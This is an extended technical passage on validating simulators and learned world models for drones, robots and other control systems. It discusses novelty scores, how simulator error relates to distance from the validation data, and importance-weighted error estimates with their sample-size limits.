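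A novelty score can also steer a controller back towards familiar states. In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias (2025) used a world model to plan a simulated robot arm's movements, and penalised plans when an autoencoder reconstructed their predicted states poorly. With the penalty, the final arrangement was closer to the goal in all three tasks, by 7% for loose particles, 27% for rope and 42% for cloth. They tested only five scenes per task and reported the best of four penalty weights for each. One of the other weights made the particle result worse than using no penalty.

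Some detectors work only after deployment. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) compares a world model's predictions with what the robot then observes, and treats a large gap as a sign of an unfamiliar state. Ward and colleagues' prediction error works similarly. Engineers have no such observations before the first flight, so they can use only scores that need nothing beyond the state and action.

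### Novelty and simulator error

A simulator may predict an unfamiliar state well. In Ward and colleagues' tests, uncertainty rose when the robot tried to grab a cable and gave up, because such attempts were rare in the training data, but they were not failures. Similarly, a drone carrying a new but very light payload may get a high novelty score while its simulated flight remains accurate.

A simulator can also be wrong in familiar states. If half of the validation samples come from cruise at 25 metres per second, every method here will classify cruise as familiar, even if the simulator overestimates the wing's lift by 5% at that speed. A low novelty score means that engineers have the data to measure the simulator's error, which may still be large.

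When the simulator is a neural network, a novelty score taken from inside it can fail along with its predictions. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) describes agents that drifted into new states where the world model's overall error was high but the reconstruction error of the policy's input stayed fairly low, possibly because the model mapped the new states to the wrong internal representation. Engineers can reduce this risk by fitting the novelty score on the validation data, separately from the simulator.

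## Does distance from the validation data predict simulator error?

Grids, distances and novelty scores all show where validation data are missing. Engineers care about those places mainly because they expect the simulator to be less accurate there. This is reasonable if they fitted the simulator to data, because fitting reduces the error near the fitting data but may not reduce it elsewhere. Validation data aren't used for fitting, but they usually come from the same flights, so a state far from the validation data is usually far from the fitting data too.

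If simulator error reliably grew with distance from the validation data, engineers could use distance to estimate the error where nobody has measured it. Few studies have directly tested whether error grows with distance, and some results that seem to show that it does have other explanations.

### Two ordering policies

*Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulator with two real deployments at a large retailer. The policies decide how much of each product to order. The simulator replays past demand, prices and delivery times, and calculates what the retailer would have received and held if the policy had ordered differently. The first deployment was a randomised trial of about 20,000 products over a year, and the second covered about 100,000 products over three months.

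For the first deployment, the team fitted a line through the real and simulated weekly figures. A slope of 1 means that the simulated figures have the right scale. The slope was about 1 for sales and 0.9 for inventory, but only 0.7 for orders and 0.67 for goods received, so real orders were typically about 70% of the simulated ones.

The team also ran the new policy in the simulator for every product, including those the old policy had managed in reality. The simulator was better calibrated for the products the new policy had managed in reality. Part of this difference comes from the comparison itself, so not all of it is evidence that a simulator is less accurate away from its data. For the old policy's products, the team compared simulated orders from the new policy with real orders from the old one. If the new policy would order 80 units of a product and the old one ordered 100, a perfect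 simulator would give 80 and the comparison would still record an error of 20.

Wang and colleagues point this out and add that the comparison does not identify what caused the rest of the difference. They did not measure any distances. Their simulator was also fitted on data from before the deployment, so it is not obvious that the new policy's products were the closest to that data. A cleaner test would run the old policy in the simulator for the products it managed, so that the simulated and real results come from the same policy in both groups.

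Their forecasting results are more suggestive. They trained one forecasting model on simulated runs of the new policy and a second model of the same design on real data from earlier policies. Both models then predicted the total volume of goods arriving.

| Training data | Average error, first deployment | Average error, second deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs of the new policy | 11.7–14.8% | 9.4–15.3% |
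| Real history under earlier policies | 14.8–16.0% | 25.2–28.1% |

The ranges cover forecasts from one to ten weeks ahead. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second policy departed further from earlier practice, which would explain why history was a worse guide to it. The simulator's accuracy may have fallen less because it calculates stock as previous stock plus arrivals minus sales, which holds under any policy. However, nobody measured how far either policy departed from earlier practice, and the deployments also differed in year, length and products.

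*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* reports a similar pattern in simulated control tasks. A world model had consistently low error along the path of the agent that gathered its training data, but a model trained on one agent's data repeatedly mispredicted what happened under a different agent's policy.

### Materials and classifiers

Schultz and colleagues, whose kernel-density score was described earlier, tested the link between distance and error more directly. They used four sets of materials data, ranging from 312 steel strengths to 6,253 superconductors, and one artificial set, and fitted four kinds of model to each, for 20 combinations. They left out random fifths of the data for testing, and also whole clusters of similar materials to get unfamiliar test points. They sorted the test points into ten groups by dissimilarity and checked in each group whether the model beat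 a constant guess at the average.

Error generally rose with dissimilarity. In 16 of the 20 combinations, a single threshold perfectly separated the groups where the model beat the constant guess from those where it did not. (They chose each threshold after seeing the errors, which makes perfect separation of ten groups easier.)

Individual predictions were harder to sort than groups. In 7 of the 20 combinations, the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of mistake accepted almost every prediction. A single prediction far from the data can be right by luck. The result for groups matters more for bounding a policy's score, because the simulation lemma uses average errors.

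The distance at which a model failed also depended on the model. For the steel-strength data, the best thresholds on the 0-to-1 dissimilarity scale were:

| Model | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Support vector regression | 0.43 |
| Linear regression | 0.78 |
| Random forest | 0.85 |
| Neural network | 0.88 |

The dissimilarity score uses only the data, so it was the same for all four models. A distance threshold that works for one simulator may therefore be far too high for another, even if engineers fitted both to the same flights.

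The evidence for combinatorial coverage is weaker. In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, Cody and Freeman (2023) trained three kinds of classifier on six public data sets, randomly splitting each data set into training and test data ten times. They divided the test examples into those a classifier got right and those it got wrong, then calculated the share of combinations in the training data that were missing from each group. This share differed clearly between the two groups in nearly every case, which they took as evidence that coverage can anticipate errors.

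The difference in group size could produce much of this gap. The decision tree was right on 92% of the rice data, so of 762 test examples it got about 700 right and 60 wrong. A group of 60 contains fewer combinations than a group of 700, wherever its examples lie, so it lacks more of the training data's combinations.

Two of Cody and Freeman's observations fit this explanation. The gap tended to grow with the classifier's accuracy, and a more accurate classifier leaves a smaller group of errors. The one case with almost no gap was a decision tree that was right 48% of the time, so its correct and incorrect predictions formed two nearly equal groups. Comparing the errors with an equally large random sample of correct predictions would have removed the effect of size.

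Cody and Freeman's main experiment tested metric learning, which transforms the data so that different classes lie further apart. The best of three methods widened the gap in 10 of 18 comparisons, made no significant difference in 5, and narrowed it in all 3 comparisons on the rice data. Cody and Freeman learned the transformations from all the data, including the test examples and their labels, which engineers could not do with states they haven't measured yet.

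Both studies are only indirect evidence about simulators. Their models predict a fixed property or a class instead of the next state. The models also learn everything from data, whereas an aircraft simulator starts from equations of motion that may hold far outside the conditions covered by flight tests.

### A strong correlation from familiar starts

Robotics researchers often validate a simulator by checking whether policies that score well in it also score well in reality. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test of a learned simulator that predicts what a two-armed robot's camera will see after each action. The researchers trained the simulator on about 600 recorded episodes per task. They ran four kinds of policy, at several stages of training, on four tasks, such as grasping a mug and threading a rope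 through clips. Simulated and real scores correlated strongly in all four tasks, although the simulated scores were slightly too high in three.

Each policy began from the same 20 starting configurations in both worlds. The team drew all 20 from the simulator's training distribution, so the result doesn't measure the simulator's accuracy from unfamiliar starts. Policies may have reached unfamiliar states later in a run, but the comparison doesn't separate those runs from the rest.

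A strong correlation between simulated and real scores doesn't show that the simulated scores are accurate. If four policies score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in reality and 0.1 higher in simulation, the correlation is perfect even though every simulated score is too high. Including half-trained policies also spreads the scores out, which makes a strong correlation easier to get. The team recommends the simulator for picking the better of two policies, and the evidence supports that use when the policies start from familiar states.

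The policies had also learned by imitating real demonstrations, so their training didn't steer them towards the simulator's mistakes. In another experiment, the team trained policies on demonstrations made inside the simulator, and one kind of policy averaged 87.9% with these and 90.3% with real ones. But people made the simulated demonstrations, and a person demonstrating a task isn't searching for flaws in the simulator's physics, as a reinforcement learning algorithm in effect does.

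### Tests on unfamiliar motion

*Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning* has the most useful figures from a real drone. The 2026 paper compares two models of a quadrotor, one that uses physics alone and one that adds a neural network to correct the physics. It gives both models' errors on the flights used to train the network, on held-out test flights, and on unfamiliar trajectories.

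| Flights | Position error, physics only (m) | Position error, with network (m) | Velocity error, physics only (m/s) | Velocity error, with network (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.101 | 0.064 | 0.225 | 0.137 |
| Test | 0.097 | 0.067 | 0.192 | 0.129 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.114 | 0.093 | 0.244 | 0.199 |

With the network, position error is 39% higher on unfamiliar flights than on test flights. It is also 18% higher for the physics model, even though that model has no network that could fail on new data, so the unfamiliar flights were probably harder to predict in general. Fast manoeuvres, for example, may be both rare in flight logs and difficult to simulate, so error can rise with distance even when a lack of data isn't the cause.

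Comparing the two models helps to separate these effects. The network cuts the physics model's position error by 31% on test flights and by 18% on unfamiliar ones, so what it learned still helps away from its training data, but less.

A quadcopter model in *Dreaming Falcon* (2025) did much worse. It predicted motion accurately on its training data, which came mostly from hover, steady flight, or steady flight with test signals added. On a recording of the change from hover to forward flight, its predictions diverged from the real motion within 50 steps (2.5 seconds). The paper suggests that the model had learned how the quadcopter behaves around a few operating points but not how it moves between them. This may be an example of a hole inside the hull, since the missing states lie between familiar ones. The recording covers only one manoeuvre, so it can't show how error changes with distance.

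Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, worked on a much larger scale, with 427 hours of data from 210 simulated tasks. They expected a world model's predictions to go wrong mainly where there was little data, and developed three signals that accurately predicted where the model would fail. They also used these signals to choose what new data to collect, and adapted the model to new environments with as few as 50 trajectories. They conclude that such failures are inherently a matter of data coverage.

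That conclusion may be too strong. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested world models on unfamiliar combinations of familiar states and actions. In one training task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, so when the agent is far from the block, it nearly always moves towards it. In the matching test task, the agent has to avoid the block. Every position and movement is familiar, but moving away from the block is rare in the training data.

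The researchers built eight such test tasks from four training tasks. To rule out errors in interpreting images, they gave some models the true positions of all the objects. In tasks with much contact between objects, the error of these models often rose by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The error rose far less, and sometimes not at all, when the agent only had to move through free space. In one navigation task, every family of model tested made more accurate predictions on the unfamiliar combinations.

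The same kind of gap in the data can be harmless in one task and do serious harm in another. Nam and colleagues explain this by which variables affect each part of the next state. While an agent moves through free space, its next position depends only on its current position and its action, so a new combination of agent and block positions does no harm. During contact, the agent's next position also depends on where the block is, so a new combination can cause errors. The tasks also differed in how much they overlapped with the training data, so contact may not explain the whole difference.

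By the same reasoning, a new combination of heading and airspeed in still air is probably harmless for a drone, but a new combination of speed, wind and payload may not be, as in the earlier example of the bending wing.

### Ranking errors without measuring them

A novelty score might rank states correctly by error and still be a poor guide to how large the errors are. Singh (2026) tested this in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, using the released neural-network simulator for the ANYmal D robot and the trotting recording described earlier. The simulator's developers use disagreement between its five predictors as a warning of error. Singh compared this disagreement with the actual error on 20 separate 400-step stretches of walking.

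Disagreement ranked the errors well. Over forecasts of up to 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 would mean that they put every case in the same order. Part of this correlation comes from both growing as a forecast gets longer, but disagreement ranked the errors better than the number of steps did. For single-step error, which the simulation lemma uses, the correlation across the 20 stretches was 0.83.

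The disagreement was much smaller than the error, by a factor of 8.3 at one step. Singh calculated how much to multiply the disagreement by so that 68% of errors would fall within it, as they should if it were a correct standard deviation. The multiplier was 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps, so no single correction works for every forecast length.

One reason is that the five predictors share 89% of their parameters, so they can all make the same mistake. In a test on four stretches of held-out walking, five independently trained networks came closer to the right scale but still understated the error, perhaps because they shared design flaws.

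All the data came from one robot trotting on flat ground, and the released simulator may have been trained on the same recording. The good ranking therefore only separates more predictable moments of familiar walking from less predictable ones. The ranking doesn't show whether disagreement would give enough warning of a fall.

Density is also a limited guide to error. *MEND* (2026) describes a detector for wrong world-model predictions in two environments. At best, it scored a randomly chosen wrong prediction higher than a randomly chosen correct one 80% of the time. Scoring predictions by their density under a single bell-shaped distribution did worse.

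### When can distance stand in for error?

Distance is probably a usable proxy for simulator error when the error changes gradually and the distance measure includes the variables that cause the error. In the five-band drone example, the error rises from each measured band to the next, so a larger error in band E than in band D is a reasonable guess. Even then, distance is better for deciding where to fly next than for estimating the error, since models fitted to the same data can fail at very different distances.

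Engineers can test on their own data whether simulator error rises with distance. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained models on data from one policy, tested them on data from other policies in the same environment, and checked whether warning scores tracked the true next-state error. With flight data, engineers could refit the simulator without any turns and plot its error on the turns against their distance from the remaining flights. They could repeat this for climbs, gusts and other kinds of flight. Running a simple physics model on the same flights would show whether the distant ones are just harder to predict. If error doesn't rise with distance within the data, engineers have little reason to rely on distance outside it.

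This test can't detect a threshold in the physics that lies beyond all the data. If band E is where the wing stalls, a drone one degree past the last validation sample may behave very differently, while one flying 10 metres per second faster at a low angle may behave much as expected. Contact is a similar threshold for a robot arm, because a gripper touching a cup follows different dynamics from one a millimetre away.

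Distance also fails to predict error when the simulator gets something wrong that affects every state. *Task-Driven Closed-Loop Design Optimization of Passively Morphing Quadrotors* (2026) compared 50 simulated and 50 real flights of a drone squeezing through a 20 cm gap. The simulator understated the drone's typical maximum tilt by 42% and its maximum rate of rotation by 15%. The real drone was 20% heavier than the simulated one, and its motors had a delay of about 14 milliseconds that the simulator didn't include. Correcting the mass, inertia and motor response reduced the two errors to 4% and 6%. The simulated drone had the wrong mass in every state, however close that state was to the validation data. Similarly, the simulated technicians in Memphis were more punctual than the real ones, even in situations that the real trial had covered.

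An adaptive opponent causes a different problem, because the real system changes. Suppose engineers validate a drone simulator with flights against an air-defence crew that always switches on its radar at the same range. After meeting the new policy a few times, the crew learns to wait until the drone is closer. The drone's speed, height and distance from the radar may all match the validation flights, so the measured distance from the validation data could be zero even though the crew now responds differently. Including the crew's recent experience in the distance measure would help, but only if someone can measure that experience.

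Wang and colleagues tested their assumption that demand, prices, costs and delivery times don't depend on the ordering policy, and found small but statistically significant differences in demand and delivery times. So even the retailer's customers and suppliers may have reacted slightly to the change of policy. An opponent trying to defeat the policy will probably react much more. If so, more validation flights against the crew's old tactics would improve the coverage figure without making the simulator's predictions more reliable.

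## How does importance weighting estimate the error the policy will meet?

Distance from the validation data is at best a hint of how large the simulator's error may be. Where validation data exist, engineers have measured the error directly, but the data may not sample states as often as the policy visits them. In the five-band drone example, half of the samples come from band A, where the policy spends only a tenth of its time. Importance weighting corrects this mismatch by reweighting the samples so that each kind of state counts in proportion to how often the policy visits it.

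### The weighting identity

For each state-action point x, let p(x) be the policy's occupancy, q(x) the share of the validation data at that point, and e(x) the simulator's mean error there. Then:

policy's average error = Σ p(x) × e(x)

= Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × e(x)

= validation average of w(x) × e(x), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The first line weights each error by occupancy, as the simulation lemma does. The second multiplies and divides by q(x), which leaves the value unchanged and turns the sum into an average over the validation data. The ratio w(x) is the weight, or density ratio. For continuous variables, densities replace shares and integrals replace sums. The error can be any quantity calculable for one sample, such as the squared difference between the predicted and measured next states.

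*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) studies these weights for fitting a model to data whose proportions differ from those of the population of interest. The density ratio is the best weight in large samples when the model cannot match the truth exactly, but unweighted fitting is best when it can. This exception does not carry over to validation, because a simulator's unweighted average error is wrong for the policy whenever the error is correlated with the density ratio across the validation data.

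Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, applied the weights to validation errors. They proved that the weighted average of held-out errors is an almost unbiased estimate of the error under the new proportions. The remaining bias arises because each model they test is trained on one fewer sample, so a simulator that stays fixed during validation avoids it. In an artificial example, they fitted straight lines to a curve using 150 points centred on 1, then tested the lines on points centred on 2. Choosing between fits by weighted validation gave an average test error of 0.077, compared with 0.356 for unweighted validation and 0.069 for the best possible choice.

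The identity holds only if the validation data reaches every point the policy visits, since otherwise q(x) is zero and the ratio doesn't exist. The simulator's error at a given point must also be the same in the validation flights as under the policy, so that only the frequencies of the points change, which statisticians call covariate shift.

Leaving out a variable can break the covariate-shift condition. Suppose the validation flights carried light payloads and the policy flies with heavy ones. In band C, the simulator's error is 0.05 with a light payload and 0.12 with a heavy one. If payload isn't among the variables, the estimate will use 0.05 for band C instead of 0.12, even if the band's weight is correct. The air-defence crew that learns from meeting the policy breaks the condition in the same way.

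### Weighting the five bands

The drone example already assumes covariate shift within each band. Dividing the policy's occupancy by each band's share of the data gives the weights:

| Band | Samples | Weight per sample | Total weight | Mean one-step error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.01 |
| B | 60 | 0.67 | 40 | 0.02 |
| C | 30 | 2 | 60 | 0.05 |
| D | 10 | 6 | 60 | 0.10 |
| E | 0 | none | 0 | unknown |

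Multiplying each band's total weight by its error and adding the results gives 10. The plain weighted estimate is this sum divided by the 200 samples, or 0.050. The self-normalised estimate is the sum divided by the total weight of 180, or 0.056. The unweighted average was 0.0235.

The two weighted estimates differ only because of band E. The plain estimate in effect gives band E an error of zero, and the self-normalised one gives it the average error of the other four bands. No measurement supports either value. The plain weights average 0.9 instead of 1, and the missing 0.1 is the uncovered share. Many programs rescale the weights to average 1, which removes this warning of missing coverage.

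The weighted estimate is much tighter than a bound based on the coverage constant, such as Ross and Bagnell's. For bands A to D alone, such a bound multiplies the average error by the largest weight, which gives 6 × 0.0235 = 0.141. This is almost three times the weighted sum of 0.050, because the bound applies band D's weight to every band.

Weighting costs precision. A common measure, due to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, is the effective sample size:

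effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 180² / 511, or about 63, so the 200 samples are worth about as much as 63 drawn from the policy's own visits to bands A to D. The ten samples in band D carry a third of the total weight. If their mean error came out as 0.13 instead of 0.10 by chance, the self-normalised estimate would rise from 0.056 to 0.066.

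### Estimating the weights

With five bands, engineers can find the weights by counting. With a dozen continuous variables they have to estimate them. One way is to train a classifier to tell the policy's visits from the validation samples. If c(x) is the classifier's probability that a point x came from the policy, then:

w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x)) × (number of validation samples / number of policy visits)

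The first factor is the odds that the point came from the policy. The second corrects for the sizes of the two sets, as both *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) and *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) do. If the simulator's log has 2,000 visits, band D contains 600 of them and 10 validation samples. A perfect classifier would give points there a 600/610, or 0.984, probability of coming from the policy. The odds are therefore 60, and multiplying by the ratio of the set sizes, 200/2,000, gives the correct weight of 6.

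The classifier's probabilities have to be very accurate when they are close to 1. If it gave band D a probability of 0.990 instead of 0.984, the weight would be 9.9 instead of 6. Both probabilities would classify the samples equally well, so training does little to correct such an error.

Importance weights can also be fitted directly, without a classifier. In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues build the weight function from up to 100 smooth bumps centred on points from the new distribution, which here would be the policy's visits. They choose the bumps' heights to maximise the average logarithm of the weight at the policy's visits, while keeping every weight non-negative and the average weight over the validation samples equal to 1. They choose the bumps' width using held-out policy visits. This suits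 simulator validation, where simulated visits are plentiful but real measurements are scarce.

In their tests with up to 20 variables, the method did much better than estimating the two densities separately and dividing one by the other. They also used the estimated weights to fit models on nine benchmark data sets. On a scale where unweighted fitting has an average test error of 1, directly fitted weights gave an error of 0.94. Weights from a classifier gave 1.06 and weights from separate density estimates gave 1.07, so poorly estimated weights can be worse than none.

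Both the classifier and direct fitting fail when the validation samples and the policy's visits are easy to tell apart. Many different probability functions then separate the two sets almost perfectly but imply very different ratios. Direct fitting can raise the weight function around the policy's visits almost freely, because its constraint applies only at the validation samples and few are nearby.

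Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call a large gap between the two distributions a density chasm. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the natural logarithm of the weight, averaged over the policy's visits. Classifiers usually estimated the ratio well when the divergence was below about 20, but their estimates were often severely inaccurate above that. In one test with a single variable, a classifier with one parameter to learn was still far off after seeing 10,000 samples from each distribution. Its error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

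To solve this, they create intermediate data sets that change gradually from one distribution to the other, estimate the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiply the ratios together. This can produce accurate weights for distributions that are far apart, but it adds no new measurements of the simulator's error. The next calculations show that even with exact weights, a few hundred validation samples become useless for weighting long before the divergence reaches 20.

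*Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) describes a newer estimator, based on normalizing flows, that may also struggle when the distributions barely overlap. The paper suggests plotting histograms of the log ratio for points from each distribution, where extreme values reveal the problem. Another option is the relative density ratio, 2w / (w + 1), which is more stable and cannot exceed 2. However, it compares the policy's visits with an equal mixture of those visits and the validation data, so it cannot replace w in the identity, and converting it back to w brings back the instability.

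Engineers can also check whether the weighted validation data resemble the policy's log, a test that the 2026 paper on simulation-based inference calls closure. If the drone's bands are numbered 1 to 5, the average band is 1.75 in the validation data and 3.1 in the policy's log. Weighting raises the validation average to 2.9, and the remaining gap comes from band E.

### Whole flights or single steps?

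The weights so far apply to single steps. Reinforcement learning researchers often weight whole trajectories instead. If the validation flights and the policy's flights take place in the same real system, they differ only in how someone or something chose the actions. The weight of a recorded flight is then the product, over all its steps, of:

policy's probability of the action / pilot's probability of the action

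The probabilities of gusts and other physical events cancel out of the weights, so engineers don't need a simulator or a record of where the policy goes. They do need to know how likely the pilot was to choose each action. A policy that always picks one exact elevator angle would give almost every flight a weight of zero.

The bigger problem is that the variance of a product of many ratios can grow exponentially with the number of ratios. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that moves round a ring of states. The old policy usually steps clockwise, and the new one usually steps anticlockwise. If each moves in its usual direction 75% of the time, each step multiplies the weight by 3 or by 1/3. The mean squared weight is roughly the number of recorded samples needed for one effective sample. It is 2.3 for one step and about 4,800 for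 ten steps, which a drone with 50 control steps a second would take in a fifth of a second.

Both policies spend the same share of time in every state of the ring, so a weight based on occupancies instead of whole paths depends only on the current action. Its mean square stays at 2.3 however long the path is.

Liu and colleagues had no record of the new policy's visits, so they could not train a classifier to find the occupancy weights. They searched for weights that make the old data consistent with the new policy, meaning that the weighted flow of steps into each state matches that state's weight. In a simulated taxi task with 2,000 states, the method's estimates were almost as accurate as those from running the new policy directly, while estimates from trajectory weights got worse as the recordings got longer. The results were similar for balancing a pendulum and controlling traffic lights.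 In the taxi and pendulum tests, the old policy was fairly similar to the new one because it was a mixture of the new policy and a less-trained version of it. Liu and colleagues also note that, in the worst case, any estimator's error grows exponentially with the length of the recordings.

These weights target the policy's occupancy in the real environment, whereas a classifier trained on a simulator's log targets the policy's occupancy in the simulator. The simulation lemma holds for either occupancy.

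### How many samples are enough?

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, proved error bounds that depend on the mean squared weight. Suppose the simulator is fixed, errors lie between 0 and 1, no weight exceeds M, and the n samples are independent. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

policy's average error ≤ plain weighted estimate + 2M × ln(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2 × mean squared weight × ln(1/δ) / n)

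For bands A to D, M is 6 and the mean squared weight is 2.55. At 95% confidence, the two added terms add up to 0.34, so these bands contribute at most 0.39, compared with an estimate of 0.050. The bound is loose because it allows for samples with errors as large as 1. If the errors barely vary within each band, the standard error of the self-normalised estimate is about 0.005.

When the mean squared weight is large, importance weighting needs many samples to estimate some error functions accurately. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews proofs that weighting is accurate for any bounded function if the number of samples is much larger than the mean squared weight. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) shows that with too few samples, the estimate is likely to be badly wrong for some functions.

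For many problems, though, the mean squared weight exaggerates the number of samples needed, because a few very rare samples with enormous weights can dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions the number needed is roughly:

n ≈ exp(Kullback–Leibler divergence)

With many more samples than this threshold, the estimate is close to the true error with high probability. With many fewer, it can be wrong even when the error is the same in every state. The same threshold applies to self-normalised estimates. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the influence of the largest ones. The divergence can therefore be finite even when the mean squared weight is infinite.

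For bands A to D the threshold is only about 2 samples, so 200 is plenty. But it grows quickly with the number of variables. Suppose the variables are independent and bell-shaped, and the policy shifts the mean of each by one standard deviation:

| Variables shifted | Accuracy of the best classifier | exp(divergence) | Mean squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 84% | 7.4 | 55 |
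| 10 | 94% | 148 | 22,000 |
| 20 | 99% | 22,000 | 490 million |

None of these shifts would look large on a plot of a single variable. With two variables, 200 validation samples have an effective sample size of about 27. With four, it is below 4. With ten, 200 samples are just above Chatterjee and Diaconis's threshold, but the threshold is uncertain by a factor of about 20 in either direction, so they may well be too few. With 20 variables, 200 samples are far too few, even though the divergence is 10, only half of what Rhodes and colleagues consider a chasm.

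Engineers also can't rely on the data to reveal that there are too few samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example equivalent to reweighting sets of 100 fair coin tosses to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The standard error calculated from the samples stayed fairly small up to a million samples, even when the estimate was still wrong. Almost none of the fair sets contain 70 heads, so the samples that should carry most of the weight are missing, and the remaining weights show no sign of a problem. The effective sample size can mislead in the same way.

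They suggest looking instead at the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, and give 0.01 as an example threshold. In the drone example, each sample in band D has a share of 6/180, or 0.033, which is above that threshold. This check can also pass when it shouldn't, for example when a single rare point carries half of the target probability but hasn't yet appeared in the data.

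### Samples from the same flight

All these results assume independent samples. Two samples from one flight share an aircraft, a set of sensors and often the same gust, so the simulator tends to make similar errors on both. If each flight contributes m samples, and the errors of any two samples from the same flight have correlation r, the number of independent samples with the same precision is:

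n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Suppose the drone's 200 validation samples come from 20 flights of ten samples each, and the correlation r between samples from the same flight is 0.3. The 200 samples are then equivalent to about 54 independent ones. Weighting had already reduced the effective sample size from 200 to 63, and multiplying the two reductions, which is a rough approximation, leaves about 17. Recording more often during each flight hardly helps, because at this correlation a single flight can never be equivalent to more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent samples, even if its log has thousands of rows.

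A bootstrap over whole flights takes this into account without a formula. Engineers draw 20 flights at random from the 20 they have, allowing repeats, and recalculate the weighted estimate. They repeat this many times and measure how much the estimate varies. If all ten samples in band D came from one flight, about 36% of the draws would leave that flight out, and the self-normalised estimate would fall from 0.056 to around 0.033. Resampling single rows would hide this dependence on one flight, because nearly every draw would include some rows from band D.

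### What clipping trades away

When a few samples carry most of the weight, a common remedy is to clip the weights at a maximum value. Another, which Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller describe for model fitting, is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 gives equal weights and a power of 1 leaves the weights unchanged. For the drone, the self-normalised estimates are:

| Weights | Estimated error | Effective sample size |
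|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.024 | 200 |
| Square root of each weight | 0.037 | 143 |
| Clipped at 3 | 0.047 | 93 |
| Unchanged | 0.056 | 63 |

Clipping the weights more tightly raises the effective sample size but pulls the estimate back towards the unweighted average. In this example, the clipped estimate is more precise but too low. This will often happen in simulator validation, because the largest weights belong to states with little data, where a fitted simulator is likely to be least accurate. Clipping can only lower the plain estimate, since errors are never negative.

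When fitting a model, researchers can choose the power to which they raise the weights by checking which fit predicts held-out data best. Engineers estimating a simulator's error can't check their choice of limit on the weights this way, because they don't know the true error. They should probably fix the limit in advance and also report the unclipped estimate.

Another option is to treat the weight that clipping removes as uncovered. Clipping band D's weight from 6 to 3 removes weight equal to 0.15 of the policy's occupancy, and the plain estimate for bands A to D falls from 0.050 to 0.035. If the error in the removed part could be anything from 0 to 1, the estimate becomes a range from 0.035 to 0.185. This range is cautious, but reporting it avoids presenting the drop caused by clipping as an improvement in the simulator.

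### Recent uses in driving and robotics

Researchers have recently applied similar weights to driving and robot tests, although mostly to performance scores instead of a simulator's one-step errors. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers road tests of self-driving cars, where one version of the software may score better only because it met easier traffic. The method compresses each recorded scene into a short list of numbers, then trains a classifier to tell two sets of scenes apart. If the method finds a moderate difference, it weights the scenes in the mismatched regions by the ratio of their shares in the two sets, clips the weights and self-normalises the result. The covariate-shift condition holds only if the compressed description keeps everything that affects the score.

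The method stops without weighting if the classifier finds no difference between the two sets or too large a one. In a test on artificial data, it applied weights when the classifier was 53% accurate, but at 65% it judged the sets too different. In the five-band drone example, the best possible classifier would be right 75% of the time on equal numbers of samples from each set, so the method would probably stop there too.

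Stopping might be too cautious in that example. Lu and colleagues show that, with exact weights and a large sample, weighting reduces the mean squared error if the squared bias it removes exceeds the variance it adds. For bands A to D, the unweighted average is too low by 0.032, so its squared bias is about 0.001. If errors barely vary within bands and the samples are independent, weighting adds only about 0.00002 of variance. Even if correlation made the 200 samples equivalent to far fewer independent ones, weighting would still give a lower mean squared error.

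In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) generate camera views from up to about 20 positions a car might reach after four seconds and score a driving program on each. They weight the scores by how close each position is to where the program planned to go, instead of using density ratios. Across 83 driving programs, these weighted scores explained 80% of the variation in scores from a full interactive simulation, compared with 70% for scoring only the first four or eight seconds without the generated views. Putting more of the weight on the closest positions generally improved the match. Because the comparison was with another simulator, it doesn't show how well the scores predict real driving. The weights always add up to 1, so a program that planned to end up far from every generated position would still get a normal-looking score, based mostly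 on the nearest one.

In *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026) weight simulated data to match real visits, the reverse of what validation requires. They use the simulated data to reduce the noise in learning from real data. They weight state-action points instead of complete transitions because, if the simulator and the real system are both deterministic but produce different next states, the ratio for a transition is zero or infinite. Weighting adds variance here too, but they can reduce it by running the simulator longer. In validation, the weighted samples are real measurements, so collecting more requires more flights.

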